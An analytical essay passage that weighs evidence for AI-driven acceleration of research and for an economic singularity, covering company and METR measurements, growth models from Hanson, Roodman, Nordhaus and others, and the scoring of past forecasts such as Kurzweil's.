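Most figures companies publish about themselves describe how much work AI does. These figures are easier to collect than measures of progress and rise much faster.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It had also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that this makes it plausible that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive, though he noted that others at METR disagree.

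One reader tested the assumptions with an example. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and every piece of code also requires a fixed amount of other work, such as thinking and planning. Even if coding became instant, she could at most double her output of code by spending all her time on the other work. Since code output rose eightfold, either the other work limited output less strictly than this, or people are now writing a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Another reader thought the second was happening, and that teams could easily test more ideas but weren't finding good ones more often.

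OpenAI has published the most detail. According to its November report, *Research acceleration*, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain the whole gain.

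Agent work grew even faster. By October, each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, eleven times as much as in May. But when OpenAI asked who had come up with the central ideas behind its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the staff working on post-training and on safety monitoring credited people with all of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

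OpenAI's measure of output changed much less. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The ratio is about 1.2, which Mother Jones calls only a small increase. It isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.9, because Epoch's figure covers other companies and a different period. Most of OpenAI's period also came before the surge in agent work, so a recent acceleration might barely show in the average. Still, if AI had doubled the pace across the industry for a full year, we would expect a ratio above 1.2.

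### Benchmark gains taken for research speed

Models can improve twice as fast on tests without improving research twice as fast. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can check, so METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Research also includes deciding what to try and noticing when a result that looks good is wrong.

METR found a gap between passing a benchmark and producing acceptable work even in programming, where checking is relatively easy. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. METR reports in its *Notes* that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the passing answers it showed them.

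METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, rose from under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR says that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its present tasks, so the measure wouldn't show whether progress beyond that point is speeding up or levelling off.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that charts of how long a task AI can complete badly overstate what it can do at work. He compared the charts with new data from inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success are far shorter than the charts predict, and that their length grew far more slowly than predicted between June and October. He concludes that the gap is widening, which is the opposite of what we would expect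 if a runaway had started.

But his choice of 80% matters a lot. We can fit the usual S-shaped success curve to OpenAI's published rates if we treat the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

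This is a rough calculation, and the 80% row extrapolates well beyond the range of the two data points. But it shows how one set of results can support both sides. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but remained unreliable at fairly short ones. If a researcher can discard failed attempts with little effort, the 50% row is more relevant. If she has to check every result by hand, or wants the agents to work without her, Naam is right to use 80%.

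In both rows, the horizon is a small fraction of the 16 hours on METR's tests, so Naam's point about how capable the agents are at real work seems well supported. His point about growth is weaker, because four or seven months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder tasks over time.

### More computing power taken for feedback

Another mistake is to credit AI with a gain that came from spending more on chips. Claude Mythos, which appeared in spring 2026, had much stronger hacking abilities than earlier models. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its abilities. A company can't keep making increases of that size.

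METR checked for this and was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Training compute could still have grown a great deal and caused much of Anthropic's progress without causing the acceleration, as long as it kept growing at the same rate as before. If compute growth slowed because money or electricity ran short, overall progress would slow too, even with AI doing the same amount of research.

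OpenAI's data are harder to interpret. By August, its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the increase came as they were using Codex more and getting more compute. Either change could explain the increase.

In November, OpenAI released figures for a more basic measure called loss, which shows how well its models predict text they haven't seen before. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The score then hardly moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, before falling steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, although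 on a chart it looks just like an AI-driven take-off.

During the flat stretch, OpenAI's models went from chatting fluently to solving hard problems in mathematics and programming, mostly because of improvements to the later stages of training. The loss reflected almost none of this progress. The measurement may also be unreliable. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

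Progress can speed up without more compute or AI feedback. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch's researchers examined four measures of AI capability in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. They attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People invented that method, and the acceleration it produced does not imply that progress will accelerate again.

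### A few months of rising rates taken for an explosion

METR measured a speed, but the intelligence explosion is a claim about how that speed changes, and a single doubling provides little evidence about that. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss whether the feedback is strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, which means whether r is above 1 in the growth equation from the last section.

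A made-up example shows how much this matters. Call the progress that Anthropic used to make in a year one "old year". Suppose that over the last year it made about two old years of progress, and its pace rose from one old year per year to about two. At least three futures fit that history. The pace could stay at two, rise by one for every two old years of progress, or double for every two old years of progress. The last two both match the past year, because going from one to two is both a rise of one and a doubling.

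| Progress from now, in old years | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace stays at 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Pace rises by 1 for every two old years | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Pace doubles for every two old years | 1.2 | 3.4 | 11.6 |

The last row reaches infinity a few days later. Ord's theorem implies that no real process could follow it to the end, because training a model takes time. But for the first six months the rows are almost the same, and METR's 95% interval for the speed-up, which ran from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.0 from 1.2. The present data therefore don't justify choosing either the last row, which ends in an explosion, or the first, which treats the doubling as a one-off gain.

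Most people cite the presence or absence of bottlenecks as their reason. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and that it wasn't confident in its current view.

After 12 months, a study like METR's could distinguish the first row from the last, because Anthropic's pace would still be two in the first and above six in the last. Such a study would require Anthropic to give outsiders access again, and its index would have to include problems that the newest models still fail.

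## Testing the prediction against economic growth

METR's estimate covers one company's progress on well-specified tasks, but the singularity is supposed to transform nearly everything people do, much of which counts as economic output. If AI systems could do any job for less than a person's wage, companies would run billions of them, and output should grow much faster than it ever has.

In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought computers would soon be able to do anything a person can, but that productivity would keep rising at close to its usual pace. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) argues that the first belief undermines the second, because machines that could do anything a person can would probably make productivity grow much faster.

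The test is whether the growth rate keeps rising until it passes some threshold. Nordhaus sets the threshold at 20% a year, a rate that doubles the economy in under four years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the more common 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also use 30%, but they measure growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so a rebound from a war or a pandemic doesn't count.

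### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who organized the 1998 debate with Vinge, found that world output over two million years fits a sequence of three periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. The figures below are rounded.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 225,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times |
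| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

If another transition brought a similar speed-up, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) concluded that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

The timing is based on past modes, each of which grew by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before the next one took over. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which draws on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists six doublings of world output between 1765 and 1995. Output has roughly doubled once more since, so the industrial mode would be due to end after one or two more doublings, around the middle of this century.

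However, this date rests on only two past transitions, and it changes if we start the count in a different year. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected the change within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years, but another of his pieces from the same year put it about a century and a half away. The pattern makes a large break in growth less outlandish, but it doesn't identify a cause, so it gives no reason to expect AI to produce one.

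### Roodman's model and the slowdown since the 1970s

David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to the same kind of history and described the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible outcomes for each date. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) presents the latest version, which uses estimates of world output since at least 10,000 BCE. This version implies that an explosion to infinite output is "all but inevitable", with a median year of 2047.

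One commenter in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* pointed out that any curve will fit the data if the forecaster attributes every deviation to unexplained error. The shocks in Roodman's model address this problem by giving each deviation a probability. He reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, whereas only a fifth should fall in that range if the model is well calibrated. Growth has been steadier than the model allows for, which makes it harder to dismiss a long departure from the trend as bad luck.

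Economic growth has departed from the hyperbolic trend. In the list of doublings, the one that ended in 1960 took 20 years and the one that ended in 1975 took 15, but the next took 20 and the one after that took even longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend. If the world economy followed a simple hyperbola that reached infinity in 2047, it would be growing by roughly 5% a year now, 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2042. Actual growth is about 3%.

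A participant in another forum thread, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, argued that Roodman's model, for simplicity, ignores the tendency of slow growth to persist, and that including it would delay his date by at least 20 to 40 years.

The slowdown probably happened because rising wealth stopped leading to more births, which also ended von Foerster's curve. A colleague of Roodman's argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that, without that link, we shouldn't be surprised that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. Roodman contrasts his result with the more common view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing. Growth can return to his curve only if something, such as AI workers, replaces the missing births.

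### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was already coming to dominate the economy. Computing has rapidly become cheaper, but that doesn't necessarily raise overall growth, because people still need food and most production requires labour, energy and materials. He argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers shift toward whatever becomes cheaper. If it is above 1, the cheaper product takes a growing share of spending and its fast growth spreads to the whole economy, but if it is below 1, that share shrinks until further improvements have little effect on overall growth.

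One of his tests concerns what consumers buy, and the other six concern how companies produce. All seven use American data ending between 2012 and 2014.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Their share fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
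| Owners of capital receive a growing share of national income | Their share has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | It shrank slightly | Negative |
| Information capital, such as software, becomes most of the capital stock | Its share rose, but software was still only 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
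| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Five tests failed and two passed. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, counts four failures out of six because it leaves out the consumer test.

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends. In his simulations, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. If the share keeps rising from roughly 40% at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80% in about 2100. This estimate is fragile because the share has risen by only about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, and at that pace it would take two centuries to reach 80%. Nordhaus also cautioned that nobody fully understands why the share rose, and that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise. The information-capital test gave a date more than a century away.

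The tests are valuable because anyone can repeat them and because Nordhaus specified how a singularity would affect figures that statisticians already collect. They are weaker as a forecast, partly because growth in his own simulation takes off only after about 70 years, with capital improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. More importantly, the data come from a period when computers could replace people in only a limited range of tasks. If AI can replace people in most tasks, the elasticity itself would change, and we could learn little about later growth from trends before 2014.

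Technology executives had complained that official figures miss the benefits of free apps and better gadgets. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology, so most of the benefit should show up in measured business output. For the rest, he calculated that even if statisticians understated productivity growth in consumer technology by 10 percentage points a year, total growth would be only 0.025 points too low. The correct figure is 0.25 points, because consumer technology was about 2.5% of the economy and 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. Even that figure, which is an upper bound, is too small to hide growth of 20%.

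### When half the economy stands still

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave a general reason why dramatic progress in AI might barely affect economic growth. In their model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarize it, AI continues a long history of automation. Growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve, so the economy can be almost completely automated and still grow slowly. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to absorb a rising share of spending.

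A worked case makes the limit clear. Suppose AI can do tasks that now account for half of output, and the other half needs people and other inputs whose supply is fixed. Let *a* be how much of the automated tasks gets done and *b* how much of the rest, both measured relative to today. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the standard formula is:

output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Today *a* and *b* are both 1, so output is 1. If the automated half becomes ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If it becomes infinitely productive, 0.5/a falls to zero and output only doubles, to 1/0.5, or 2. At that limit the automated goods are free, and people spend all their money on the other half.

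How low this ceiling is depends on the elasticity and on how much AI leaves undone.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if half of output can't be automated | Ceiling if a tenth can't be automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times today's output | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The table assumes nobody changes jobs, but people who lose work in the automated half would look for it in the other half. If half the workforce moves, and twice as many workers get twice as much done, then *b* rises to 2 and output to 4. If only a tenth of output cannot be automated and everyone ends up working there, output can rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The gain would be smaller if the remaining tasks also depend on land or machines, or if they take a long time to learn, as a surgeon's job might take ten years.

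If AI can do every task, no slow half remains to limit output. With enough machines, *a* and *b* both rise without limit, and so does output. The last few tasks to be automated therefore have a disproportionate effect on growth, and we could infer little about growth from knowing that AI can do 90% of jobs.

A ceiling also doesn't determine how fast output reaches it. If output takes 30 years to double, that adds about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, which would be very good for a generation. If it doubles in two years, the economy grows by 41% a year, which is above anyone's threshold, before growth stops at the ceiling.

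### If AI can replace workers everywhere

Erdil and Besiroglu assume the opposite, that AI can flexibly do most or all of what workers do, and ask what standard growth models then predict. They argue that such AI would lead to explosive growth in three ways.

AI would restore the old feedback loop, since higher output would pay for more AI workers, some of whom would do research. Judging from past data, doubling research effort raises productivity in the American economy by only about 0.32 of a doubling, so research alone would not sustain the loop. But output also buys machines and AI workers for ordinary production. If doubling these raises output by more than 0.68 of a doubling, the two effects add up to more than 1 and growth becomes hyperbolic. Economists usually assume that doubling both factories and workers doubles output, so the model easily meets this condition.

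Growth could explode even without new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware able to match a human brain's computation cost about $15,000 per worker. In their model, the economy then grows by more than 30% a year if people save and invest at least 20% of income, which many countries do. At $50,000 per worker, the share they must invest for the same growth rises to about 46%. Hardware that matches the brain's computation may also not match its work if the software is poor.

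Finally, automating many jobs at once could cause a burst of growth even if output later levels off, as in the two-year doubling above.

They weighed these arguments against nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods and services that people provide. They found that critics rarely say how much growth a given bottleneck would still allow, and that regulation would have to hold worldwide for a long time to prevent explosive growth. But they did not think they had refuted the objections. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". They had little confidence in this estimate because they were applying economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

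This is compatible with what Aghion and his co-authors found. In these models, full automation could produce an explosion, but a few tasks that are hard to automate could prevent one. Disagreement about the outcome is mostly about whether AI, including robots, will be able to do those last tasks, and economic theory can't settle that. Some economists also doubt the research half of the loop. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a round-up of the debate, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found each step of AI progress costing more than the last.

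### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), dismissed much of Kurzweil's book but took the falling cost of computing seriously. He thought computers might go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, so that their contribution to growth would fade. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, and each activity would then improve at the pace of computing. He noted that progress in communications rose from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% once communications became digital.

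Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how much more of it people buy as it gets cheaper. If the price falls a thousandfold, total spending on computing rises more than fivefold with an elasticity of 1.25, and falls by the same factor with an elasticity of 0.75. Computing's share of the economy stays the same only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, and thought the elasticity was so far "a bit greater than one, but not a lot".

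In Nordhaus's data, information equipment became about 21% cheaper a year and took a growing share of consumer spending, while video equipment became 11% cheaper a year and its share shrank. For computers overall, he found that an elasticity of 1.25 matched the rise in their share from 2.0% to about 2.6% in a decade.

With the same elasticity, and prices falling about 10% a year, computers would take about 150 years to reach half of all spending. If prices halved every year, computers would take about 22 years. So computers could transform the economy within a generation even with an elasticity only slightly above 1, provided that prices fall fast enough and the elasticity doesn't drop as people's most urgent uses for computing run out.

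Quiggin reissued the argument in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He posted it again in November and applied it to tokens, the units of text that AI companies sell (Quiggin, 2026). Tokens are becoming much cheaper and demand is growing fast, but companies building data centres need demand to grow fast enough for revenue to rise as well. Quiggin cited a chart on which spending on tokens had flattened, and thought it a bit more likely that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others alone. He added that "no one can tell for sure". A short flat stretch could also mean that customers are still working out what to do with the newest systems.

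### How long growth could lag

Official forecasters expect growth far below what a singularity would produce. According to *AI's phony war?*, a newsletter article from April 2026, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project American growth of under 2% a year for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs, one of the most optimistic big banks, expects just over 2%. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would make the economy about 0.7% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be.

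These forecasts are evidence against the claim that an economic singularity is already under way. They are much weaker evidence about whether one could begin soon, because a fast-growing activity hardly affects total output while it is small. Suppose AI produces 1% of output and that amount doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. Suppose also that the price of what AI produces stays the same.

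| Year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 14.7% |
| 6 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 37.7% |

For the first two years, growth would look like an ordinary boom. Four years later, it would exceed Nordhaus's threshold. If the price of AI work collapsed as its quantity grew, the rise would come later or not at all.

The history of computers suggests a longer lag. The price of information and communications equipment fell by 10 to 20% a year from about the 1960s, but the effect on American productivity became large only in the late 1990s, and it faded within about a decade. AI could spread faster, because people can use much of it on machines and networks they already have. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years in building AI workers reduce predicted growth only slightly, but those workers can take over jobs without any reorganization.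 Where a company has to reorganize around AI, or a regulator has to approve it, the lag could be closer to the three decades that computers took. A lag of between a few years and about thirty seems reasonable, and flat growth in 2027 would be consistent with any lag in that range.

Output could also remain a poor guide after the lag. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* argues that real GDP (total output adjusted for inflation) is only weakly related to prosperity across the different paths that technology might take. It also argues that, of two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly. The worked case above shows how this can happen, since an infinite supply of half of what people buy counts as one doubling of GDP.

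Some of Nordhaus's tests could give an earlier indication than total growth. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of investment depend on what people actually pay, so errors in adjusting for quality barely affect them. But data-centre construction will raise the investment share whether or not AI turns out to be useful. A sustained rise in capital's share of income, together with faster growth in output per worker outside the technology industry, would be much harder to attribute to construction.

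## Scoring predictions whose dates have passed

Economic data may take decades to show whether a singularity is coming, but some people who predicted one gave dates that have already passed. Henry Adams expected progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025 at the latest. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Both were plainly wrong. For most other forecasters, the result depends on how we score their predictions.

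To score an old prediction fairly, we need its original wording, its deadline and a judge other than the person who made it. If the wording is loose, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) recommends looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could prove wrong, without making the claim stronger or weaker to suit ourselves. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs no such interpretation. But when the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, readers had to study his paper to find out what would count as one.

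Even then, it remains unclear whether some predictions came true, and we should count these separately. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. Its score is 48% if a partial hit earns nothing, 57% if it earns half a point and 67% if it earns a full point.

### Vinge and Moravec

Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. It is fair to call this prediction wrong, because nobody in 2023 could have built a superhuman intelligence with the chips and knowledge they had. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, had a METR time horizon of less than four minutes. A defender could say that Vinge predicted only the "means", and that the methods behind GPT-4 will turn out to be enough once companies have more chips,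 but companies did not have those chips by 2023.

His wider window is still open. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he was right about 2005. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, he will have been wrong about the later date, but we can't calculate how wrong because "surprised" isn't a probability. If we read it as 90% confidence that it would arrive by then, his Brier score would be 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

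In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain does about ten trillion calculations per second, and he predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed, and with it humanlike performance, by 2010. He was half right. Supercomputers reached the speed in the early 2000s, but none of them could think like a person. Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold, and supercomputers passed the new figure before 2010 too.

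Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money. People forecast grind, such as faster chips, fairly well. But mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem, because they know that insights don't come on schedule. A forecast that derives a date for AI from computer speed is therefore sound only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. Vinge's date had the same weakness, since he based it largely on hardware.

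### Kurzweil's record for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil has the most testable record, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in great detail. He later graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 (86%) as correct. He added that some of the others were partly correct.

Stuart Armstrong thought someone other than Ray Kurzweil should check Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A second group of volunteers from the website Youtopia graded them separately. In 2020 he did the same for the 2019 predictions, using 105 statements and 34 assessors. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

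| Predictions for | Judge | True or weakly true | Undecidable | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | – | – |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Excluding undecidable statements, the first group judged about 48% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 correct, and the second group about 34%. For 2019 the figure is 26%, and the assessors called more than half of the statements flatly false. He did worse looking twenty years ahead than ten, which is a reason to be careful with his date of 2045, given forty years in advance.

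The 2019 assessors agreed with one another moderately well. With the five grades numbered from 1 to 5, the standard deviation for a typical statement was 0.97. It would have been about 1.4 if the assessors had spread their grades evenly and 2 if half had said "true" and half "false". They were unanimous about five statements, all about virtual reality, and graded all five false. In one, Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. They gave one of their best grades to his prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases stored almost every move they made.

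### Why the grades differ so much

Much of the gap between 86% and 42% may come from how each judge divided the text. One reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that Kurzweil might count as one prediction a group of connected claims that Armstrong counted as several. Suppose a forecaster makes six correct predictions and describes a new device in four sentences, but nobody builds the device. If we count the device once, he gets 6 out of 7, or 86%. If we count each sentence, he gets 6 out of 10, or 60%.

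Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also raise the forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore gets half marks, even though the intelligent roads he predicted didn't exist, because he also predicted that most local roads would stay conventional.

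Readers also disagreed about what Kurzweil's words meant. A statement that people use some device could mean nearly everyone, many people or a few. One reader thought Kurzweil called something "common" once it was on sale, even if it was expensive and few people owned it. The judges may also have got facts wrong. Volunteers might not know that a new product exists, while an inventor who follows every prototype might overestimate how many people use it. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of many futurists, later gave Kurzweil a lower score than either group of volunteers did.

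None of these percentages measures skill directly, because they ignore how hard each prediction was. In his instructions for the 2019 round, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told assessors to mark "People will breath oxygen" as true. A forecaster can therefore raise his score by adding obvious statements. He can also predict the same trend many times, for example with separate forecasts for laptops and supercomputers that all depend on faster chips.

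Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that getting even 30% right is much better than chance, since most of the statements were too specific for anyone to get right by guessing. That seems true, but a better comparison would be with what other informed people expected at the time, because random guessing is easy to beat. One reader recalled that as a high-school student in 1999, he marked in the book's margins which predictions he believed. Comparing Kurzweil with him would still overrate the reader, because agreeing with a good prediction is easier than thinking of it.

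### Wrong in kind, or only early

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he predicts the right developments but expects them about ten years too soon. This fits several of his misses. One reader said that automatic transcription, live captions and translation in ordinary conversation became good enough only in the few years before 2020, and that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the methods of 1999. The same reader thought Kurzweil was generally much better at predicting software than hardware or biology.

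Other predictions missed because Kurzweil misjudged which technology manufacturers would use or what people would want. He expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. He expected people to prefer meeting in virtual reality even when the other person was nearby, but most people didn't want to. By 2019 schools had been able to teach most classes online for about ten years, but they preferred not to. In 2020 most classes and meetings did move online, as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019, but because of the pandemic, which he hadn't given as the reason. Armstrong had told his assessors to ignore the pandemic.

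Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039. Most of the list should be true in 2029 if Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, or in 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects. But a higher score in either year would be weak evidence for him, because most of his statements stay true once they become true, and almost any list of plausible inventions will do better if we wait long enough.

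Kurzweil's own account of his work also makes it hard to excuse his predictions for being too early. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of change because technology businesses often fail by getting the timing wrong, even when their inventions work. Allowing him another ten years would move his singularity from 2045 to 2055, and assuming that everything takes twice as long as he thought in 2005 would move it to 2085.

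### When people say AI will arrive

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, but Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, usually taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The predicted years varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years.

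The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away, and 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts fell between 16 and 25 years. A forecaster who picks this range can claim to be working on something important, and will probably have retired before the prediction can be proved wrong. Fifteen of the 95 predicted dates had already passed without AI arriving, and those failed predictions had also clustered around twenty years.

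This is a good reason to distrust a new prediction of twenty years, but it doesn't show that it is false. If people say every year that AI is twenty years away, one of them will eventually be right. The cluster also contains only about a third of the predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence. A person who thinks AI is 150 years away has little reason to publish a date, so the database probably leaves out many people with long timelines.

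The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. Predictions based on expert intuition went into one group and those based on other reasons went into the other, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

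Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers work specifically on AI with general, human-like abilities.

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some are very small. AGI researchers may expect AI soon because they understand it best, or they may have chosen this work because they already expected AI soon. We can't tell which from the table, but it does show that we should ask what kind of expert made a prediction before giving it extra weight.

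Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau. If the law were true, most predicted dates would fall near the end of the forecaster's life. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% would fall in that range, so the law failed this test.

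A looser version of the claim is that people expect AI within their lifetimes. This is often true, but it is poor evidence of wishful thinking, because a 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years will probably expect to live to see it.

### Grading AI 2027

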